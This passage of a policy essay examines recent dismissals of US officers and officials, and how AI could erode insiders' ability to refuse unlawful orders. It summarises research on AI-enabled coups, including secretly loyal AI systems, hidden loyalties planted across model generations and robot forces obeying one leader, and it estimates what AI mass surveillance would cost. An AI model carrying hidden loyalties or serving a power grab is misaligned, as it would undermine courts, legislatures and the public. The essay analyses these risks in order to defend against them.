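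Hegseth can block an officer's promotion, which can end a career without a dismissal. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that he had struck four officers from a list of about three dozen whom the Army wanted to make one-star generals, reportedly after the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, had refused to remove them. Two of the four were Black and two were women. The Pentagon called the report false and said that it promotes people on merit. NPR's *Leaning into culture war flashpoints, Hegseth says he has transformed U.S. military* (2026) describes bipartisan criticism of his interventions in promotion boards, the panels of officers who recommend whom to promote.

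Driscoll repeatedly warned the White House that the removals and blocked promotions were leaving the Army too few experienced officers for future senior commands. He resigned on August 31, 2026.

### The 20% cut

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth told junior officers and enlisted leaders at Quantico, Virginia, that the military would have 20% fewer generals and admirals. "I call it accountability and long overdue," he said, according to ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). News reports differ on how much of the cut he said had already happened. According to NPR, he said that he had achieved a 10% reduction and was aiming for 20%. According to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026), he said that roughly one in five had already gone, through firings or cuts to positions.

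In a memo of May 5, 2025, reproduced by Seapower (2025), Hegseth ordered cuts of at least 20% in active-duty four-star positions, at least 20% in National Guard generals and at least a further 10% in generals and admirals overall. He has since doubled the overall figure, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. The change would remove about 170 active-duty generals and admirals from chains of command and leave around 680, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026). The order applies to posts, and the services can abolish a post without firing its holder by merging two commands or giving one to a lower-ranking officer.

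The first 10% cut is hard to see in the number of generals and admirals. ABC News' *Hegseth targets military's top brass for deeper cuts* (2026) counted 841 on active duty just before the speech, while the planned cut used a baseline of roughly 800 positions. Hegseth may be counting abolished posts whose holders have yet to leave, or the two figures may cover different groups. Myers (2026) reported in *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* that on December 1, with a month to go, neither Hegseth's office nor the services would discuss progress towards the target.

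A reduction in the number of posts could be used as a purge, though it isn't one in itself, because whoever chooses which 170 or so to cut could choose them based on who holds them. Outsiders can't check this without a list of the posts and their holders.

### Intelligence officials, the FBI and inspectors

Haugh led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Trump fired him on April 3, 2025, a day after the activist Laura Loomer visited the White House to urge the removal of officials she considered disloyal. Loomer said publicly that Haugh and his civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, lost their posts because they had been disloyal to Trump.

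Kruse was dismissed from the Defense Intelligence Agency after it estimated in June 2025 that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The estimate was preliminary, and it contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had obliterated the programme. In May 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had removed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which had contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said that she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. The timing does not prove that any of the three lost their jobs over these findings, but other analysts may well conclude that they did and write more cautiously.

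The Justice Department was more open about its reasons. On January 31, 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered the removal of eight senior FBI officials. He wrote that the department's leaders could not trust them "to assist in implementing the President's agenda faithfully". He also demanded the names of everyone at the bureau who had worked on cases from the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The FBI's acting director, Brian Driscoll, resisted, and the bureau at first supplied employee numbers without names.

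The FBI fired Brian Driscoll that August, along with Steven Jensen, who ran its Washington field office. In a lawsuit, they and another former official allege that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said his own job depended on removing agents who had worked on investigations of Trump.

Trump had already dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, on January 24, in brief emails that cited changing priorities. Later, while the Pentagon inspector general's office was investigating Hegseth, he said it "has been weaponized", according to Space War.

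### The case for the dismissals

Elected leaders have to be able to choose the people who carry out their policies. Three- and four-star officers serve at the president's pleasure and keep their rank only while they hold a post for which the president has nominated them. Kori Schake, a critic of the dismissals who worked for George W. Bush's National Security Council, accepts that a new administration has the right to military leaders it trusts, according to Reader Supported News' *Hegseth Is Purging Military Leaders With Little Explanation*.

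Hegseth's main argument is that earlier administrations had already politicised the armed forces, above all by promoting people because of their race and sex. He told the assembled generals in September 2025 that it was "nearly impossible to change a culture" with the same people in place, RTÉ reported. He describes the present force as colour-blind and merit-based. General Milley's alleged conduct and the war-college survey also give some reason to be suspicious of senior officers.

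The administration also thinks there are too many generals. Hegseth has said that the United States won the Second World War with seven four-star generals and now has 44. This is a good argument for abolishing posts, but it doesn't explain the best-known dismissals, because Trump replaced Brown, Franchetti and George with other officers.

Dismissals by past presidents provide some precedent. Truman removed MacArthur, and Barack Obama replaced two successive commanders in Afghanistan. One of them, Stanley McChrystal, lost his post in 2010 after a magazine quoted him and his staff disparaging civilian leaders. The public knew what MacArthur and McChrystal had done.

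### The case against them

Cohn thinks the administration is removing officers for reasons other than competence or performance. Days before the first dismissals, NBC News reported that Hegseth had given Republican members of Congress a list of officers he meant to fire. Most had been close to Biden's defense secretary, had worked on diversity programmes or had voiced opinions that Trump's allies disliked. Cohn sees efforts to make the military representative of the population as a protection against stacking, because a mixed officer corps is hard to align with one party. On this view, ending those efforts makes the dismissals more dangerous, because a stacked army is more likely to obey a questionable order at home.

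The other main objection, which Baumgartner and colleagues also raise, is that officers will stop speaking frankly. Schake told reporters that the administration was "squandering an enormous amount of talent". Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA officer, compares the removals to what the agency used to study in China and Iraq.

Some critics, including one in a Salon opinion piece, say Hegseth chose people to dismiss because of their race or sex. NPR notes that many of the prominent firings were of Black or female officers with excellent records. Hegseth has also removed many white men, including George, Allvin and Slife. The pattern deserves an explanation, but he rarely gives reasons, so outsiders can't confirm or rule out discrimination in any single case.

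### Whether this is a purge

The FBI removals fit the description best. Bove's stated reason concerned people's future loyalty, and some of those dismissed had done nothing worse than work on cases their superiors had assigned. Hegseth said he fired the military lawyers because they might be "roadblocks", which is also a reason based on what they might do. Most of the generals were dismissed without a stated reason, so it is unclear whether their cases fit.

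Few of those removed had a hearing or an appeal. A four-star general has no right to keep the post, but career FBI agents have legal protections, and some of them are asking courts to enforce them.

The clearest evidence of a purge is which officials the administration removed and how quickly. In its first five weeks, it removed inspectors general, FBI leaders and the military's top lawyers, all of whom could have objected to an order or investigated it. These removals came before most of the disputed orders of 2025, including the boat strikes and the domestic troop deployments.

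The evidence on successors is mixed. The law requires a chairman of the Joint Chiefs to have served as vice chairman, service chief or head of a combatant command, unless the president waives the requirement. Trump waived it for Caine, who had held none of these posts. Cohn nonetheless says Caine is by all accounts a fine officer. LaNeve came from Hegseth's office. But Caudle and Wilsbach were conventional choices, since both had held major four-star commands.

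There is less evidence that those who remain must prove their loyalty. Nobody has asked the armed forces to swear an oath to Trump. The FBI has reportedly used polygraph tests to find out whether staff had criticised Patel, which is closer to a loyalty test.

"Purge" is therefore a fair word for what happened at the FBI and to the lawyers and inspectors. It fits the dismissals of generals less well, and on present evidence it hardly fits the 20% cut. The military dismissals are also on a far smaller scale than Turkey's purge, which removed almost half the country's generals and admirals. Even 20 dismissals would be about 2% of the 841 American generals and admirals now serving, so any large effect would have to come from careful selection of whom to dismiss or from fear among those who remain.

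### The lawmakers' video and its aftermath

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, including Senators Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, released a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Kelly, a retired Navy captain, was the easiest to punish because retired officers who draw a pension remain subject to military law. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him and began proceedings to reduce his retirement rank and pay, and Kelly sued.

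On February 10 a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the six lawmakers. Two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked the action against Kelly. He held that courts had never applied the limits on active-duty soldiers' speech to retired service members, let alone to one who sits in Congress. The government appealed.

The lawmakers had only restated existing law, and a grand jury and Judge Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, protected them. But serving soldiers cannot rely on Leon's reasoning, since it depends on Senator Kelly being retired from the military. They also saw the government try to punish Kelly for describing a duty that appears in their own manuals.

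### Refusals since 2025

The best-documented refusals came from career prosecutors. In February 2025 Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, resigned rather than drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. At least six other prosecutors left over the same order. Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general who had given the order, then signed the request for dismissal himself, along with a career lawyer who agreed to sign. The judge dismissed the case permanently, so the government could not revive the charges as leverage over Adams.

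In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the US attorney in eastern Virginia, left under pressure after his office found too little evidence to charge two of Trump's opponents, James Comey and Letitia James. His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, had been Trump's personal lawyer and never prosecuted a case. She obtained indictments of Comey and James within three weeks. In November a judge threw out the charges because the government had appointed Halligan unlawfully. In Minnesota, about six prosecutors resigned in January 2026, reportedly over pressure to investigate the widow of Renee Good, a woman whom an immigration officer had shot dead. Their office still brought the conspiracy case against 15 people that June.

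In all three places, the administration found someone else to do the work, as Nixon did in 1973. The refusals in New York and Virginia achieved more because a judge had to approve the next step.

There is much less evidence about soldiers. On September 2, 2025, US forces hit a boat in the Caribbean and then struck again, killing two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The second strike closely resembles the Pentagon manual's example of a clearly illegal order. The admiral in command, Frank Bradley, told lawmakers that the wreck was still a lawful target because it might have held drugs. No refusal by anyone involved has become public. The campaign of boat strikes had killed more than 200 people by the end of September 2026.

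Holsey reportedly had reservations about the strikes and retired about two years early, but he never said publicly that he left because of those reservations. The common description of his retirement as a protest is therefore an inference. Similarly, George was removed a few weeks after the war with Iran began, but no public evidence connects his removal to doubts about the war.

The one clear public resignation over Iran is that of Joe Kent, whom Trump had appointed to run the National Counterterrorism Center. He left in March 2026, saying that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Others doubt that the war is legal without Congress's approval, a question that an individual pilot is badly placed to settle. Rachel VanLandingham, whom Shulkitas quotes, calls the military "a firewall made of parchment" against unconstitutional war when Congress will not use its own powers.

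According to court testimony, Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops deployed in Los Angeles in the summer of 2025, raised concerns about supporting an immigration operation in MacArthur Park. A Border Patrol chief responded by questioning his loyalty to the country. The operation went ahead in July.

Lawyers can resign the same day without risking prison, and a court filing shows who did and didn't sign it, so a higher number of known refusals among lawyers may not mean they are braver than soldiers. Military refusals could also happen in classified planning rooms and stay secret for years, as many did in the 1960s.

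### The posts that matter most for AI

Some little-noticed dismissals matter more for checking the misuse of AI than the most famous ones. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the service chiefs give advice and train and equip forces, but operational orders go from the president through the defense secretary to commanders such as Holsey. Brown, as chairman, therefore had no authority to veto a strike or a surveillance programme.

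The NSA's director and general counsel are the important posts for surveillance, because the agency's lawyers decide how it may search what it collects. The general counsel, April Doss, lost her post in the summer of 2025 after conservative activists attacked her. In January 2025 Trump also removed three of the four members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism surveillance. A lawyer who approves an automated search in effect approves every result it produces, so replacing that lawyer matters more than it did when analysts ran each search by hand.

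When software proposes targets, the commander's legal adviser can question its method before anyone uses it. After that, the people who handle individual strikes may assume the method is sound. The top military lawyers supervise these advisers and influence their careers. The dismissal of those top lawyers could make advisers more cautious about objecting, though there is no direct evidence yet that it has.

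Decisions about buying AI models mostly belong to political appointees, such as the under secretary who handled the Pentagon's conflict with the AI company Anthropic. Every new president replaces these appointees. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, is the more independent check. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The office reports to Congress every year, so the cut may leave lawmakers knowing less about whether an AI targeting system picks out the right people.

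## How AI reduces the number of people an executive needs

A leader who purges officials still has to replace them, and each replacement may refuse orders, leak or change sides, as Maduro's intelligence chief did. If software does an analyst's work, the leader has no post to fill, and no analyst can ask for the order in writing or describe it to a committee afterwards. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the best-known account of where this could lead.

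### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought argues that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers can withhold their help, which spreads power through society. AI that surpassed the best human experts could end that dependence in three ways.

An AI system has singular loyalty if its makers built it to obey one person or a small group above the law and the institution it works in. This loyalty can be open. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks secret loyalties would most likely come from the head of an AI company, who could use one generation of AI systems to hide the loyalty in the next. Exclusive access means a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. A president with such access could get better legal and strategic advice than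 Congress, the courts or the opposition.

A head of state hardly needs secrecy to gain the loyalty of military AI. Davidson told AXRP that a president could say military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. This would sound like existing practice, since today's military AI follows instructions and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. Davidson thinks an army of robots loyal to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but is not confident that the text prohibits it.

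Forethought expects people to object to AI systems loyal to a single leader, but gives several reasons why the objectors might lose. Leaders want obedient systems even when they have no plan to seize power, and they have the authority to insist on them. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, or when it has too little context to judge. If its makers train it to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, it may carry out an illegal order. In a war, officials may deploy it before anyone has fixed the problem. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president brings AI into the whole executive branch with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the president continues and replaces human staff with loyal systems.

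Once robots and drones can fully replace soldiers, a president who commands enough loyal ones could stage a coup by force without human troops. Davidson suggests that 10% of the forces might be enough if the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. In Singh's theory, coup plotters have to convince undecided officers that the outcome is settled. They would not have to convince machines designed to stay idle. Forethought also describes leaders who hack the military's systems or secretly build a separate robot force.

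A leader could gradually remove checks on their power without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers in full, and selectively against opponents, while loyal AI systems replaced officials who might object. Forethought is especially worried about automation in bodies that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions. AI could also help with the bluff that Singh describes. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell them all at the same moment that a coup had already succeeded.

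The gradual route deserves more attention in the near term because it mostly depends on software that can do office work, while the route through force depends on machines that do not yet exist.

### Why states have needed their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to seize power. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because states needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it draws its security apparatus (the police, intelligence services and armed forces), because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Members of those forces can also refuse particular orders.

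Automation would weaken both ties. Better surveillance could also let a government break up protests before they grew, and large crowds seem to be one reason soldiers defect. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate for ordinary reasons such as saving money and keeping up with rivals. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and therefore need less from their citizens. The comparison is imperfect because oil states still have human soldiers.

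Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department, makes the legal version of the argument in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president is entitled to control everything the executive branch does, but in practice nobody can supervise almost three million employees. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders as president "and nothing will happen".

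Rozenshtein suggests that a White House could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then require officials to check their memos and decisions against it. Officials would in effect have the president's opinion on every decision, down to individual wetlands permits. To keep the model accurate, aides could occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it where the president disagreed.

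AI would also expand what the president can do with existing law. Congress sets harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will overlook minor offences. If software detects every offence, officials will punish far more people under the same laws than Congress intended. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience and would give power to the companies that build the AI as well as to governments.

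O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, turn these worries into a research agenda. They do not oppose AI in government, and some of them want a lot of it. But human officials have reasons to resist an unlawful order, such as their own values and the fear that a later president will prosecute them, and AI systems would by default have neither. AI would weaken the check that officials provide in four ways: there would be fewer people, fewer witnesses, less time to object, and closer monitoring of the officials who remain.

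### Fewer people

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used the Maven Smart System, an AI system that helps find and select targets, with a staff of 20. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports performance comparable to that of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The veto-point formula gives a sense of what this could do to refusal. It gave 50 people who each refuse 2% of the time about a 64% chance of blocking an order. Suppose AI reduces the 50 people to five and the refusal rate stays the same. The chance becomes

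1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%

A purge that left all 50 people in place but cut each person's refusal rate to 0.2% would have the same effect. When refusals are rare, the chance of a block is roughly the number of people multiplied by the refusal rate, so it makes little difference which of the two falls tenfold. A leader who did both would face a chance of only

1 − 0.998^5 ≈ 1%

Automation could achieve as much as a purge while attracting less attention, because agencies have good reasons to automate that are unrelated to loyalty.

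However, the result depends on which people remain. Suppose five of the 50 are senior officials who would each refuse 15% of the time, and the other 45 are clerks who would each refuse 0.5% of the time. With all 50 in place, the chance of a block is about 65%. If AI replaces the clerks, it falls only to about 56%. If AI replaces the senior officials and 40 of the clerks, it falls to about 2%. Agencies usually automate routine work first, which would preserve most of the chance of a block. But some clerks' jobs matter more than this calculation implies, because a clerk who never refuses an order may still tell others about it.

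A large number of AI agents would not make up for the missing people. Copies of a model have the same training and usually the same instructions, so nearly all of them will accept an order that one accepts. If an agency ran 1,000 copies and each had an independent 2% chance of refusing, at least one refusal would be practically certain. Because the copies decide alike, they count in the formula as a single decision with a 2% chance of a block, as would 1,000 officials who all follow one superior.

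Models' answers vary somewhat at random, so a few copies of a model might refuse a request while the rest comply. Those refusals would hardly slow a leader down, because the operator can rerun or reword the request. When an official refuses, by contrast, the leader has to find a replacement, and colleagues may notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep restocking its workforce with copies. Using identical copies would work against the leader only if the model reliably refused, since every copy would then refuse at once.

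### Fewer witnesses

Many abuses became public because someone who worked for the government disclosed them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, Abu Ghraib and Snowden's disclosures as examples. Agencies will design their AI systems to protect secrets, so officials may give those systems the work they most want to hide. A bypass would also be harder to discover, because it would need fewer people like the Watergate burglars or the Iran-Contra pilots. And if an AI system hacked a rival politician, investigators might be unable to prove that the government was responsible.

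Software can also keep a much fuller record than people do. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a reply to Rozenshtein, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects presidents to have their own AI adviser in the Oval Office. The adviser would generate large volumes of records, some of which the president would have to preserve under the Presidential Records Act. Congress could refuse to fund the adviser unless it kept its prompts, outputs and logs.

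Logs would be better evidence than a witness's memory, but only if someone outside the executive could read them. DiNapoli notes that a president's exchanges with AI raise questions of executive privilege, the president's claim to keep advice confidential. The executive would also run the computers that store the logs. The NSA destroyed its early watch-list reports. The SHAMROCK file survived because a junior employee had kept it, but an automatic deletion rule would delete such a file along with the rest.

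### Less time to object

Some of the refusals described earlier worked by causing delay. Colonel Kim Moon-sang held up Yoon's helicopters for 40 minutes, and in 2004 the Justice Department's lawyers argued with the White House for weeks. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days, according to Kahn and colleagues. Commanders want that speed for lawful attacks, but it also leaves a legal adviser less time to ask where a target came from.

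Rozenshtein imagines a more extreme case, in which US software detects a foreign intrusion into the power grid, chooses a response and disrupts the attacker's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of it a minute later, and the president learns of it at breakfast. No one could refuse to carry out the response, because officials would have made the decision when they approved the software's rules, perhaps years earlier.

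Judges would be short of time too. They can block a policy before it does harm only if it takes a while to carry out. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that otherwise the people it injures have to sue afterwards, which is harder, especially against the federal government.

Losing the chance for a person to object could do the most harm when nuclear weapons are involved. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain wrongly believed that war had begun, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to launch a nuclear torpedo. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether humans could still disobey if AI systems controlled dangerous weapons.

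Most government work is less urgent than this. An agency that uses AI to screen tax returns could easily wait a week before acting on the results, but a leader who expects objections has a reason not to wait.

### Closer monitoring of the officials who remain

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, sent federal employees an email offering them a way to resign. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to sort the replies. Meta could not have stopped this, because anyone can download Llama 2 and run it on their own computers. DOGE later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. It is unclear how far DOGE got with this. But the same method could assess the tone or loyalty of every email, memo and chat message in the government, and federal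 employees have little legal right to privacy in their work communications.

Feaver's model suggests that such monitoring would be most effective at deterring quiet delay. Software could compare how long each office takes to carry out each instruction and identify the slow offices.

Monitoring could also make it harder for officials to refuse orders as a group. The Justice Department's leaders were able to threaten a mass resignation in January 2021 because they had first talked to one another. Officials who think that software reads all their messages may never find out how many of their colleagues agree with them.

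### A worked example: reading a country's messages

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in 1989, in a country of about 16.4 million people. That is one employee for every 180 inhabitants and one informant for every 87. The employees had to be politically reliable. *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei* (Münkel, 2015) reports that nearly all of them belonged to the ruling party, as did about half the informants in 1988.

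These totals overstate how many people watched dissidents, because the Stasi also spied abroad and ran prisons. The branch that dealt with churches, culture and the opposition had almost 1,500 full-time staff, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records. It could closely watch only a small part of the population.

Suppose a government today wanted to read everything that a population of 16 million wrote to each other. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

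- Each person sends 20 messages a day, with an average length of 25 words.
- A human analyst reads 200 words a minute for eight hours a day, works 220 days a year and costs $50,000 a year.
- A model processes two tokens per word, including its instructions and its short answers. (Tokens are the fragments of words by which AI companies measure and charge for use.)
- The government pays $0.10 per million tokens for a small model, or $5 for one of the best.

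The population writes 8 billion words a day. Reading them would take about 83,000 analysts at work every day. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the government would need to employ about 138,000, more than the Stasi's entire full-time staff, at a cost of $6.9 billion a year. A model would process 16 billion tokens a day, which would cost $1,600 with the small model and $80,000 with the best, or about $600,000 and $29 million a year.

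On these assumptions, the model is between about 240 and 12,000 times cheaper than the analysts. Even if any one of the inputs were wrong by a factor of several, cost would no longer prevent a government from reading everything.

The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 320 million messages sent each day, it would produce 32,000 false alarms daily. If each took a person ten minutes to check, the government would need about 1,100 employees to check them all. With one error per 1,000 messages, it would need about 11,000. A leader who mainly wanted to frighten people might not bother to check, since a warning to the wrong person also spreads fear.

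The calculation leaves out how the government would get the messages. Many are encrypted, and phone and internet companies would have to hand over the rest. It also leaves out the cost of storage and engineers. Reading messages would also miss the kind of unwritten conversations that informants heard in kitchens and churches.

Using a model to read people's messages is better suited to watching officials, because their employer already holds the messages. The Stasi's Main Department I watched just under 300,000 soldiers and civilian staff. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, it had 2,223 staff posts and 22,585 informants in the late 1980s, about one informant for every 13 people it watched. If 300,000 people each wrote 2,000 words a day at work, a model could read it all for between $120 and $6,000 a day, and the government would not have to recruit any informants among them.

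### People who only approve

Many governments promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what the machine recommends. That person provides a check only if they would notice a bad recommendation and reject it. But people may rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, a tendency called automation bias. They may then accept a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

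In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

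Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Based on later reporting, they think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the software was less to blame for the strikes, but there would still have been few points at which someone could refuse. A small number of commanders would have set the threshold, and officers below them would have applied it thousands of times.

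The experimental evidence on soldiers is more encouraging. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training may explain the difference, but the study could not prove it.

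The cadets did not face an enemy or a commander in a hurry, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The experiment also tested whether people can spot a wrong answer. An official who receives an unlawful order through an AI system has a different problem, because the system may have correctly found the person the leader asked for.

More accurate software may not reduce these errors. A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of them with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The human check could therefore be weakest where the system has the best record, because people stop checking after months of correct recommendations. But rejecting a machine's advice is not always safer. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding their combat system's correct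 identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

Armies that use AI still need people to carry out attacks. The 20 people who operated Maven replaced support staff, but not pilots, mechanics and ground crews. AI systems also create jobs whose holders could refuse to cooperate. Engineers have to connect the systems to agencies' records, and the owners of those records have to allow it. An engineer who understands the whole system may know more about its purpose than the clerks it replaced. However, there are few such people, and they do much of their work only once, before anyone has given a suspicious order.

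Jack Goldsmith, one of the Justice Department lawyers in the 2004 dispute over Stellar Wind, raises several objections in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein. He doubts that the US government has the competence to build a presidential model within three to five years. He also thinks it is unclear what the model would learn. After the boat strike of September 2, 2025, Trump said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike, and Goldsmith asks how a model trained on the president's preferences would have predicted that. He adds that presidents may want to keep delegating, because people lower down know things that the White House does not.

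Rozenshtein concedes that a system that controls everything is unlikely soon, but argues that a model only has to represent the president better than existing officials do. Such a model would be easiest to introduce where officials make large numbers of similar decisions. A government could already use a model to score every asylum application, and adjust the model to reject or accept nearly everyone. Rozenshtein thinks even a 10% increase in executive power would matter a great deal, because Congress is already so much weaker.

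Goldsmith also argues on democratic grounds that if the law constrains the AI, an elected president who uses it to carry out a lawful programme is hardly a dictator. This is a strong reply to anyone who values bureaucratic delay for its own sake. It is a weaker answer to the worry about unlawful orders, because it assumes that someone has made the AI follow the law. Rozenshtein points out that nobody is sure how to do that, and suggests imagining the same power in the hands of the politician one trusts least.

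The people who check the executive can use AI too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI could strengthen institutions by improving their records and reducing corruption, if it mainly supports human oversight rather than replacing it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI tools could give whistleblowers an untraceable way to reach inspectors general and Congress. One official with a good model could also search thousands of pages for the few that prove an abuse, which used to take an investigative team. But these tools help only people who have the documents, and the executive has the most data and decides who else may see it.

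### What AI can take over in late 2026

The US government's April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning they can influence decisions with legal or material consequences for a citizen. The Justice Department had 114 of these and Homeland Security had 55. The figures do not show how many officials the software replaced, and the most secret uses are unlikely to appear in a public list.

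The table shows what current AI can do at each of the five steps an order passes through from a leader to the people it affects.

| Step | What AI can do now | Who is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Find precedents and loopholes, draft an opinion | A lawyer with authority to sign, and someone to appear in court |
| Tasking | Rank cases, write plans, assign work and check progress | Officials who control budgets and staff |
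| Data | Combine and search records | People and companies that grant access, engineers who connect the systems |
| Analysis | Read, translate, sort and summarise nearly anything in writing | A few people to check the results, if the leader wants them checked |
| Action in the field | Send warnings, propose targets, steer some drones | Officers to search and arrest people, soldiers to hold a building |

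AI has replaced more human judgment in analysis than in any other step. NSA analysts read 150,000 SHAMROCK telegrams in a month. If each had 100 words, a model could read them all for between $3 and $150 at the prices assumed above. Once the leader has the data and a lawyer's signature, it therefore takes far fewer people than it did to carry out surveillance and select opponents.

Armed repression and the unlawful retention of power still need many people. AI has flown an F-16 against human pilots in mock dogfights, but no robot can climb through a window, push past a barricade of furniture and drag a lawmaker out of a parliament. Yoon would still need soldiers for that today, as he did in 2024. But with AI, he would need fewer people to list whom to arrest, and he might not have to ask an official like Hong Jang-won to help find the people on the list.

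## What legislatures, courts and inspectors can do

As software takes over officials' work, fewer insiders can refuse an order or tell anyone about it. More then depends on legislatures, courts and inspectors, which have to learn what the executive is doing in time to stop it, with less help from insiders.

### Congress

Congress learns about secret programmes mainly from the executive. A president may tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations, and the Bush administration briefed a similarly small group on Stellar Wind. One member of that group, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules forbade. The programme continued, and the public learned of it more than two years later.

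A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. If an official refuses to comply, the committee has to either ask the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, to prosecute or go to court itself. In April 2019, a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

Congress can also refuse funding, as it did for the Contras. Automation makes this power less useful. In the earlier example of a state that reads all its people's messages, human analysts would cost $6.9 billion a year, which no budget committee could overlook. A small model could do the reading for about $600,000, which an agency could include under another budget heading.

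The president can veto new statutes, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. But if a law expires on a fixed date, a president who wants to keep the power it grants needs Congress to renew it, and a veto can't extend it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was such a law. It let the intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, with the help of American companies and without a court order for each target. The agencies also collected Americans' messages to and from those foreigners, and could search them without a warrant.

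Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. This was a serious loss for the executive, because the government estimates that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). The privacy group EPIC blames the lapse on Republican leaders' refusal to allow votes on reforms. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Trump had also chosen a loyal housing official, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and that Democratic support for renewal collapsed.

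Collection under FISA Section 702 continued after the statute expired because the secret surveillance court had approved another year of it on March 17, 2026. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, explains that such approvals outlast the statute. Companies that receive orders under them must still comply. After March 17, 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two Republican committee chairs have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An expiry date doesn't restrain a president who claims the same power from another source, as John Yoo did for George W. Bush.

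### Courts

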